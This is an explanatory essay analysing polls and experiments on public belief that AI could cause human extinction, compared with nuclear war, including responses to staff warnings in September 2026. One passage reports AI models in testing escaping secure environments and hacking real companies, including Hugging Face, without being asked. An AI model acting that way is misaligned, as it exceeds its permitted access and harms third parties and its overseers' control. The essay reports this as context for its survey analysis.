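In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities instead used an open question, asking 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand. In results weighted to match the adult population, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, and 9% AI.

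In a 2023 YouGov poll in Britain, people chose from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war and 17% chose AI. Both figures were lower in the 2024 survey, which had no list, but probably for different reasons. Many people in the 2024 survey wrote "war" without mentioning nuclear weapons, and the researchers counted those answers separately. Together, war and weapons of mass destruction reached 75%. No similarly large related category explains the drop for AI. Nearly everyone in the 2024 survey also gave three answers, while people in the YouGov poll seem to have chosen about two on average. That should have made the 2024 figures higher, but AI's still fell by almost half.

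The simplest explanation is that some people find extinction from AI plausible when a pollster mentions it but don't think of it on their own. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may instead think of AI but leave it out for fear of looking silly. As a rough check, it asked Americans in an April 2023 survey to guess how many other Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, since people may be more honest about others than about themselves. The median guess was 13%, while 9% gave that answer for themselves. A few people may have hidden their own view, or people may just overestimate how alarmed others are. Either way, not many people seem to be hiding this belief out of embarrassment.

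The figure was also low outside Britain. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, asked a similar open question earlier, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

These questions measure salience only in a limited sense, because they raise the subject of human extinction and ask people to name the cause. Gallup's question about the country's most important problem, which few people answered with nuclear war in the late 1960s, doesn't suggest a subject. A Briton who writes "nuclear war" when asked about extinction may not have thought about it for months.

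### Likelihood, severity and worry

People who rank nuclear war above AI may think it is more likely, more harmful, or both. A survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019, before ChatGPT, asked about likelihood and impact separately for 15 global dangers. Each person rated only about five dangers, so most people who rated AI did not rate weapons of mass destruction. On average, respondents put the likelihood at 45% for harmful consequences of AI and 49% for weapons of mass destruction. The average impact score was 2.29 for AI, the second lowest after failure to address climate change, and 3.04 for weapons of mass destruction, the highest of all.

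Risk analysts often multiply the two:

expected harm = likelihood × impact.

Multiplying likelihood by impact gives 1.03 for AI and 1.49 for weapons of mass destruction, which is about 45% more. If the impact scores had been equal, the difference in likelihood would have produced a gap of only 9%, so most of the gap came from impact. The multiplication is only a rough guide, because it assumes that a danger with a score of 3 is one and a half times as bad as one with a score of 2. The labels also matter, because "weapons of mass destruction" refers explicitly to mass death, while "harmful consequences of AI" could mean anything from a biased hiring program to a catastrophe.

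Questions about extinction remove this difference, because everyone dies in either case. Answers should then differ mostly because people think one is more likely than the other, and in YouGov's 2023 poll they differed widely, 70% against 44%. The two surveys are compatible if many Americans think AI will probably do harm but are less ready to believe it will kill everyone.

YouGov asked separately how likely people thought various causes of human extinction were and how concerned they were about each. For nuclear weapons, 70% thought extinction at least somewhat likely and 66% were concerned. For AI, the figures were 44% and 46%. Given the poll's margin of error of about three points, concern matched likelihood about equally well for both. The gap was much wider for an act of God, which 62% thought likely but only 42% were concerned about, perhaps because some believers accept or even welcome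 the prospect.

Rethink Priorities pointed out that someone who says they are "very concerned" may mean that extinction from AI is probable, that it would be terrible, or that the thought makes them anxious. It therefore asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. About 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Worry was more closely related to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting human extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that people find it easier to picture losing a job than extinction.

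That pattern resembles the one Fiske described for nuclear war, but Rethink Priorities asked about worry only in relation to AI, so its poll cannot show whether AI worries people less than nuclear weapons do. YouGov came closer to a general measure of feeling in September 2025, when it asked people how thinking about the end of the world made them feel. In that poll, 17% said scared, 9% excited, 22% both equally and 52% neither. But the poll was mostly about religious prophecy, and many of the 52% may not believe in it.

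In the 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Concern about nuclear weapons was nearly the same in both groups, 70% and 69%, so the difference can't be due to users being more anxious about everything. This is evidence against the idea that using AI makes it feel safer, but age could also explain the difference if young people use AI more. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI, twice the share among those aged 65 and over, while concern about nuclear weapons did not vary with age. People who used AI tools by April 2023 were also early users, who may have followed the debate about AI's risks more closely.

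Familiarity with AI products made some people less worried. One person who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement explained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not even take down text messages reliably. People who judge AI by such products may consider it harmless while those products work badly.

### Public, expert and forecaster estimates

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of the public and experts. In October 2023, 396 registered American voters and about 120 AI researchers rated 18 dangers from AI, from loss of privacy to human extinction. They used one slider to rate how likely each danger was in the next decade or two and another to rate how large its impact might be.

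Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did, and the difference was about twice as large for impact. Both groups considered existential dangers, such as the collapse of civilisation, much less likely than economic or ethical ones but more severe. Voters therefore did not treat the most frightening outcomes as the most probable, which they might have done if dread had overwhelmed their judgment. Probability neglect could still affect what they feel or which policies they support.

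Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not conclude that the voters were wrong. Voters may overestimate the dangers because subjects like terrorism are vivid and upsetting, but researchers may underestimate them because they have reasons to play down risks from their own work. The researchers had all published at leading machine-learning conferences, but they were a small, self-selected group. Only 120 of the 8,000 whom the team emailed agreed to take part. Knowing how to build an AI system also may not help much in predicting whether one will destroy civilisation.

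Numerical estimates make the comparison look more exact than it is. College graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, close to the 3% from the specialists in its tournament. Rethink Priorities reports a much higher median for the public, about 15%, from its own earlier US survey. That is five times the specialists' figure and about 40 times the superforecasters'. College graduates are not typical of the country, but the gap between the two surveys is wide enough to suggest that "the public's estimate" depends a great deal on who runs the survey and who answers it.

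A median can also hide how divided people are. In the Rethink Priorities survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was about 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%.

Contradictions within the public's own answers are better evidence of error, because finding them requires no experts. A nuclear war that kills everyone is one way for humanity to go extinct, so

P(extinction from nuclear weapons) ≤ P(extinction from any cause).

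Early in a 2023 poll, before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 83% were at least somewhat concerned about one or more specific causes of it. Someone who is concerned about a specific cause should also be concerned about the end of the human race, so at least 40% of respondents gave inconsistent answers.

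YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event likelier than a broader one that includes it. The name fits only loosely, because the poll asked about concern rather than probability. People may also have become more concerned as they read the list of threats. If so, many of them had no settled level of concern for the poll to record. The inconsistency is easier to see for nuclear weapons than for AI. Nuclear weapons concerned 23 percentage points more people than extinction in general did, while AI concerned three points more. The smaller gap does not mean that people's views on AI are better founded, because fewer people were concerned about AI to begin with.

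A few of the reasons people gave for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's statement were also factually wrong. One person wrote that AI "will only do as programed", and another that companies could control exactly what their products do. Developers train today's AI systems on data and cannot specify every response in advance, so these beliefs are false however likely extinction is. They were also uncommon. Comments about human control made up 9% of those from people who disagreed, or about 3% of the whole sample, and some of these expressed the more defensible hope that governments would regulate AI well.

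None of this shows that the public is wrong to rank nuclear war above AI. Most of the questions gave no time frame, and the ranking could differ between the next ten years and the next hundred. In April 2023, 9% of Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The two dangers also overlap. One of the 18 scenarios in the survey of voters and experts was a race to develop AI that led to fighting between the United States and China. A respondent who expected such a war to go nuclear could reasonably have chosen either AI or nuclear war.

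### Is nuclear war the wrong comparison?

Another objection is that comparing AI with nuclear war gives people a false picture of AI. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024), the security experts Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack accepted that AI needs urgent attention but argued that the comparison is misleadingly simple. It evokes the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, an image from the early Cold War, and leaves out what scientists later learned about nuclear danger. They preferred to compare AI with nuclear winter, in which damage spreads in complex and uncertain ways through the climate and other global systems. AI, they wrote, was already setting off chains of disruption by spreading disinformation, increasing polarisation and weakening people's shared sense of reality. They also feared that thinking of AI as all or nothing would repeat some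 of the most dangerous habits of the arms race.

Their essay was about how to think about policy, but it suggests one reason some people reject the Center for AI Safety's statement. If people think of nuclear war as an explosion, AI will seem mild by comparison. At least one comment that Rethink Priorities collected fits this explanation well, describing AI as not on the level of war, "which can wipe us out in an instant."

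Climate change doesn't fit this explanation well. It is slow, works through global systems, and resembles nuclear winter much more than a bomb. Yet people who disagreed with the statement often ranked climate change above AI, and 34% of Americans chose it as a likely cause of extinction in August 2025, twice as many as chose AI. People can evidently take a slow danger seriously. Describing AI as a slow cascade might make the comparison more accurate without making anyone more concerned.

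Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's examples also change the subject somewhat. Disinformation and polarisation are serious harms, but the original statement made a claim about extinction. A person could accept their comparison and be very worried about both harms, yet still think that AI will never kill everyone.

Their argument may be better evidence of how people picture nuclear war. The Americans interviewed in the early 1980s imagined everyone being blown up at once. If a nuclear war ended humanity, famine after a nuclear winter would be a more plausible cause than the explosions. People may be correct to rank nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction, but they have a poor reason if they do so because they imagine explosions covering the planet.

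The comparison also hides that people judge nuclear weapons partly by who owns them. YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about North Korea having nuclear weapons and 80% about Russia, but only 30% about Britain or France. "AI" on a list of dangers has no named owner, though some people have one in mind, like the respondent who was less afraid of a rogue AI than of governments using AI against their own citizens. Someone with that view might agree that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons and still reject a statement about extinction.

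Researchers could measure how much the comparison matters by showing one random group the statement as it stands, another a version that ends after "global priority", and a third a version that mentions nuclear winter. YouGov ran a similar test in 2023 on a proposed six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders' warning of profound risks, and 60% when it added the critics' reply. Only about a third of the 1,000 respondents saw each version, so differences this small may be due to chance. If wording has a similar effect on the Center for AI Safety's statement, removing nuclear war from it would change agreement by a few points at most. But respondents to the pause question didn't have to rank AI against another danger, and many of the people who disagreed with the statement objected to that ranking.

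## September 2026: warnings from AI company staff and the public response

Hundreds of AI leaders had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but it was a single sentence and gave no probability. In September 2026 a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. Pollsters were asking Americans about it within days. Like *The Day After*, the episode tested how the public responds to a warning, but it came without notice, so researchers could not plan to survey the same people before and after.

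### The warnings and the break-ins

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 7 or 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but felt locked in a race. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether and objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

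Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He gave the estimate of more than 10% as his personal view, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees at AI companies tended to be more concerned. Researchers had expressed similar worries and given similar estimates before. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. It was more unusual for people still working at Anthropic to agree in public with someone who had just left.

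The warnings followed reports that AI models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Nolan writes that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marks wrote that models from several developers had escaped secure test environments and hacked into real companies, "even though no one asked them to do this." Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause training while they investigated.

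These incidents gave the public something concrete to picture, which the debate about extinction had lacked. They are good evidence that an AI system can do damage nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that one could kill everybody. Someone who read about them could reasonably become much more worried about further break-ins and only slightly more worried about extinction. Polls cannot easily separate the effects of the break-ins from those of the warnings, because both reached the public within weeks of each other.

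Several company leaders then supported slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay published on 12 September for deliberately pacing gains in AI's abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already dismissed fears about AI as a way to generate cybersecurity business. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that he can sell more chips if AI grows without restrictions.

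President Donald Trump sided with the sceptics. On 11 September he told a reporter that he had no concerns about extinction but worried about failing to win in AI. Three days later he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax and compared it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

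### What the September polls asked

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, with 17% calling it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. About half thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

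Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found an even larger majority concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Both questions are worded so broadly that people can express concern without thinking extinction likely. "Eventually" has no end date, whereas Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, and many things could "potentially" threaten human survival. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will ever wipe out humanity could honestly tell Public First that the risk is moderate and tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. If a third pollster asked her whether extinction from AI was likely, she would say no. The International Business Times headline *Almost Three In Four of Americans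 Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) replaced Quinnipiac's "concerned" with "fear", which makes the answers sound more like felt risk than they were.

Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This is surprising so soon after the break-ins, in which AI acted on its own. But a forced choice shows little about how much people worry about the less popular answer. The same was true of the polls that made people choose between AI and nuclear war. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Both results can be true if people worry about rogue AI but worry more about criminals and governments using AI.

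There was broad support for action on AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Support for stopping work on powerful AI depended on which other options a poll offered. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. Most people in the CBS poll also preferred slowing to stopping. As with support for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s, people didn't have to give anything up to answer this way, so these answers count as professed belief.

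### Did belief rise?

SmarterArticles sums up the month as "The belief rose on cue. The behaviour did not." The rise in belief is hard to establish. The blog compares the Politico poll from September 2026 with a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Politico figure, 63%, is ten points higher, but it comes from a different polling company and counts people who saw a "moderate risk". The woman with the 5% estimate would be counted in the 63% but not in the 53%, without having changed her mind.

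Quinnipiac provides better evidence because it asked the same question before and after the warnings. In September, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from its poll of 30 March. Because the question is about daily life, it could miss a jump in concern about extinction, but the result is evidence against the idea that the September warnings made Americans more pessimistic about AI in general.

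There is much better evidence for a slower rise in concern. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI grew from 37% in 2021 to 52% by the middle of 2026 (SmarterArticles). Among young adults, the share had reached 55% by August, when Coxon was still at Anthropic (Cirrone, 2026, *Majority of young adults say they are 'more concerned than excited'*). The warnings may have added to this rise, or many people may have agreed with Hubinger because they had been growing more concerned for years.

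### Parties and expressive responding

Some of the people who told pollsters that AI might destroy humanity may have been showing which side they were on rather than reporting a belief, which is called expressive responding. A Trump supporter who privately worries about AI might call the risk small because the president calls it a hoax. An opponent of Trump might say "almost certain" just to contradict him. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump as having recast the AI safety debate in starkly personal terms, the sort of change that gives people a side to signal.

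Expressive responding is different from taking a cue. Someone who trusts Trump and comes to think extinction less likely after hearing him call it a hoax has changed her belief, whether or not she had good reason to. She would give pollsters the same answer as the supporter who was still privately worried.

The two parties' voters differed slightly in the Politico poll. Among people who voted in 2024, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. Harris voters were also more likely to favour a pause, by 58% to 44%. If the whole gap in perceived risk came from one side's signalling, the sincere figure for both groups would be between 60% and 70%, so party loyalty cannot have produced the majority. Most Trump voters were also disagreeing with Trump, so their answers are unlikely to have been a show of support for him.

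The poll may have come too early to show the full effect of Trump's opposition. He had already played down the danger, but he wrote his "hoax" posts on 14 September, the second day of Public First's three-day poll. Voters often take longer than that to learn where their party stands. A later poll with the same question would show whether the gap grew.

In 2023, YouGov found that liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to be concerned that AI would end humanity, at 42% and 45%. By 2026 the figure for liberals had risen to 61%, while the figure for conservatives was practically unchanged at 44%. If conservatives had been copying Trump's attitude, their concern would probably have fallen. Their party's influence may have offset a general rise in concern, but the simpler reading is that only liberals changed their views.

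Liberals could have had sincere reasons for this. A Democrat was president in 2023 and a Republican in 2026, and people who distrust a government have reason to expect it to handle a dangerous technology badly. The parties are similarly divided over nuclear war. YouGov found that most Democrats, but only about a third of Republicans, thought the United States was likely to get into one, a wider gap than the one between Harris and Trump voters on AI. Democrats who think the president is reckless may sincerely expect a war rather than be signalling.

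In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some people may also have chosen the gloomiest answer about AI to express that distrust. If supporters of both parties did this, comparing the parties would not reveal it, because the figures for both would be higher.

Expressive responding means giving a survey answer to show party loyalty rather than to report a belief. The usual test is to pay a random half of respondents for correct answers and see whether the gap between the parties shrinks. This doesn't work for questions about extinction, because nobody can yet check the answers. But researchers could pay for correct answers to factual questions about AI, such as whether a model had broken into an outside company's systems during a test. If Trump voters acknowledged the break-ins more often when paid for correct answers, some of their unpaid answers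 were probably expressive.

### The October fear survey

In October, a different survey seemed to show that Americans had become intensely afraid of AI. Each year, Chapman University asks Americans how afraid they are of dozens of things and ranks them by the share of people who are afraid or very afraid. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, reported that people were now more afraid of AI than of a loved one getting cancer.

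In the ranking behind the comparison, AI "harming the political process" was third, with 51.9%, and a loved one's serious illness was fourth, with 51.8%. Chapman surveyed 1,221 adults, according to カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese article on the results, so a tenth of a percentage point is about one person. Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025) gives the usual margin of error as 3.5 to 4 points. The ranking counts how many people are afraid of something but shows little about how afraid they are. Someone could be mildly afraid of what AI will do to elections and terrified of a parent's cancer, and Chapman would count her once for each.

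AI entered the top ten for the first time in 2026 partly because Chapman had not asked these questions before. Ayhan, in *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, a Turkish translation of a report on the survey, notes that the researchers had added separate AI items that year. Most of the older fears had also become less common since Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025):

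| Afraid or very afraid of ... | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% |
| the US entering another world war | 55.3% | 58.0% |
| AI harming the political process | not asked | 51.9% |
| a loved one becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% |
| a loved one dying | 55.3% | 50.6% |
| economic or financial collapse | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| AI hurting the economy | not asked | 49.7% |
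| biological warfare | 52.3% | 48.2% |

A score of 51.9% would not have made the top ten in 2025. Fear of AI overtook fear of a loved one's illness because the figure for illness fell by seven percentage points, and nothing obvious happened that year to make people less afraid for their families. When unrelated fears fall together, a change in the sample or the questionnaire is at least as likely to be the cause as a change in how the public feels.

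Fear of AI replacing people in the workforce, the only AI fear that Chapman University had measured before, did not rise. In 2025, 49.2% of respondents had this fear. In 2026 it was outside the top ten fears, so the figure was at most 47.3%, the percentage for the tenth-ranked fear. The fall of at least 1.9 points could be due to chance, but it doesn't fit the idea that fear surged.

The survey also doesn't measure how people reacted to Coxon and Hubinger, because Chapman collected the answers in April, though it published them in October. The AI items near the top are about politics and the economy, and a person who fears fake videos at election time may have no opinion on whether AI will kill everyone.

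Nuclear weapons have fallen in Chapman University's ranking of Americans' fears. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) found that 55.8% of respondents feared Russia using nuclear weapons and 55.0% feared North Korea doing so. Russia's use of nuclear weapons still ranked eighth in 2025, at 53.7%, but no nuclear item reached the top ten in 2026. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that Iran using nuclear weapons was in the top 25, just ahead of AI replacing workers.

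Another world war was the second most common fear in 2026, and one of the few that had grown. Christopher Bader, the sociologist who founded the survey, thought the recent conflict with Iran had contributed. Americans have long assumed that the next world war would be nuclear, so many of the 58% who feared one may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. The survey therefore doesn't show that fear of AI had overtaken fear of nuclear war.

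In Chapman's survey, 46% of people who used AI at least once a week feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. YouGov had found the reverse in 2023, when frequent users were much more likely than non-users to be concerned about extinction. The two polls asked about different harms, and weekly users in 2026 were a far more ordinary group than the enthusiasts of early 2023. Seth Benzell, an economist at Chapman, expects fear to fall as more people use AI, but Chapman's researchers say they cannot tell whether using AI reduces fear or fearful people avoid it.

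### Protests, politics and chatbots

SmarterArticles gives three main signs that people did not act on their fear of extinction: few had joined protests, AI was missing from Gallup's survey of national worries, and people went on using chatbots. The protest and Gallup evidence dates from earlier in the year, so it cannot show how the public responded to the warnings.

The protest took place in London on 28 February 2026. About 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, one of the organisers, called it the largest protest yet about AI safety. That is far fewer than the 50,000 women who demonstrated against nuclear testing in 1961, and it suggests that very few people were willing to give up an afternoon to protest about AI. But the march took place more than six months before Coxon resigned, and it was in Britain, while the polls on belief are American.

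Gallup's March survey measured how much Americans worried about 16 domestic problems, and 61% worried a great deal about healthcare. The blog infers that AI was not among the 16 because Gallup had found no reason to include it. That would reflect Gallup's judgment, but it doesn't show how much respondents worried about AI, since they could not rate a problem that was not on the list. Gallup's open question about the country's most important problem is a better test of whether people think of AI unprompted. Comparing the answers from August with those from October would show whether the warnings brought AI to mind.

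People did act against AI in 2026, though mostly for reasons other than the risk of extinction. Marketplace reported that bipartisan opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, was hardening in many communities by the autumn, and that data-centre construction was an issue in Minnesota's midterm campaign. A data centre takes land, water and electricity from people who live nearby. Residents can also realistically hope to stop one by going to a council meeting, while they have no similar way to stop the development of superintelligence. This fits the evidence from the nuclear era that people act when they think it will help. Some opponents may also have been worried about extinction and taken the only local opportunity they had to act.

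The midterm elections of November 2026 are a poor test of whether people believe AI could cause human extinction. Voters who cared about the risk had to find candidates who disagreed about it, and then rank it above prices, healthcare and a conflict with Iran. Those who thought the danger was real but distant had a sensible reason to vote on something else. Politicians had begun to offer voters a choice on AI. On 3 September, before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. They formally unveiled it on 23 September, which left about six weeks for it to become a campaign issue.

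Continued use of chatbots is the weakest of the three signs. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and more than half of all respondents thought AI likely to destroy humanity. These views are consistent, though the blog treats them as a puzzle. Hubinger fears future systems, and a person can think that today's chatbot is useful and that its successors may be deadly. More than a billion people use AI, so one person quitting would also barely change what the companies earn or build. A mass boycott might, but each person who joined would have to believe that many others would too.

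People who agree that the danger is high still act differently. Coxon left a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, and gave up his career in the industry. Hubinger, who agreed with him about the risk, stayed to work on the problem. Someone who knew only that Hubinger still worked at Anthropic might well infer that he thought AI was safe. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. According to Coxon, some colleagues had looked at rural property, which would be a costly private precaution if they bought any.

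The case for a real gap between belief and behaviour is strongest for the 17% who told Public First that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. They would represent more than 40 million American adults. If one in a thousand of them had marched, the crowds would have been more than a hundred times larger than the one in London. Some of them may think the end is centuries away, and others that nobody can prevent it. Still, it is hard to believe that so many people hold this view the way they hold beliefs about their own health or jobs. Many probably chose the most extreme answer on a short list without much thought.

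The blog appeared on 12 October, five weeks after Coxon's post, which is very little time for a movement to form. Women Strike for Peace organised its demonstrations in 1961, six years after radioactive rain fell on Chicago. PauseAI's next march in London can be compared directly with the one in February, which drew 300 people. But Joseph Miller, who runs the group in Britain, says that each of its protests is bigger than the last, so a somewhat larger crowd would not by itself show that the warnings had moved anyone.

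## Experiments that test messages about AI catastrophe

The polls of September 2026 could not separate the effect of the warnings from that of everything else in the news. An experiment can, if researchers decide at random who sees a message and compare those people with others who did not. Two teams of political scientists ran such experiments on AI in 2024. Two later studies, a campaigners' test of rival messages and a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, had no such comparison group. Nearly all of this research measures what people say they believe, and little of it measures what they feel or do.

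### Headlines about extinction

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third samples were American, and the second was half American and half British. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not pick out convenient results afterwards.

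Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines, each with a short lead text. One group read only about existential threats, another about present harms, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would see different subjects in the same tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

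The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group:

| Rating | First measured | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

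The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point both times. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests and did not reappear in June. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If all 69 were false, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four "significant" results by chance.

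In the June experiment, people in every group, including those who had just read about extinction, rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. The likelihood ratings do not show this, because someone can think biased hiring is far more likely than extinction without worrying about either.

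The impact ratings are hard to take literally, because on average people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms. The Germans in an earlier survey similarly rated AI surveillance as worse than AI destroying humanity. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how possible people think a catastrophe is than of how bad they think it would be. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about feelings towards AI and gave people a petition to sign in the earlier experiments, but in their article they test the distraction hypothesis only with the three kinds of rating.

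### Ranking messages against each other

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to take a step such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

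This method is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last. The scores only compare the themes with each other, as in the polls that made people choose between AI and nuclear war, so one theme must come last even if all six would lead people to protest, or if none would. The test had no control group, and nobody signed anything. It measured which messages people thought would motivate them, not what they felt or did.

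Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, which means people chose its messages as best and worst equally often. A better-written message about extinction might have improved that theme's score too, though extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Extinction did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

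Trippenbach and his co-authors work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, including the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State. They have good reason to want accurate results, since a campaign built on the wrong message wastes money. But they also present the test as validation of a strategy they recommend, which is to win public support by talking about everyday harms, then use that support to pass rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Their focus groups give some reason to doubt this strategy, because participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

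### Moving the date closer

Perhaps catastrophe fails to move people because it seems distant. In construal level theory, the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman propose that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. For example, people think of a holiday next year as a chance to relax, but the day before they leave they think about passports and taxis. An event can seem distant because it is far away in time or space, because it would happen to other people, or because it is unlikely. If the theory is right, telling people that a danger will arrive soon should make them picture it more concretely, and they might then worry more.

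In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people respond more strongly when AI is forecast to replace workers sooner. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group read no forecast. According to UC Merced's abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs or more supportive of a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern compared with the control group but did not change policy views.

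UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself, and suggests that people may have found it more believable. But two forecasts can have almost the same effect even when only one effect is statistically significant, so this result does not show that a distant deadline worries people more than a near one.

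Among the four main studies, Menon and Zhang's came closest to measuring felt risk, because they asked people how worried they were. But people answered just after reading about the threat, and nobody observed what they did afterwards. The study was also about unemployment, so it is only indirect evidence about extinction. And reading a date for an event may not make it feel close, especially to people who doubt the date.

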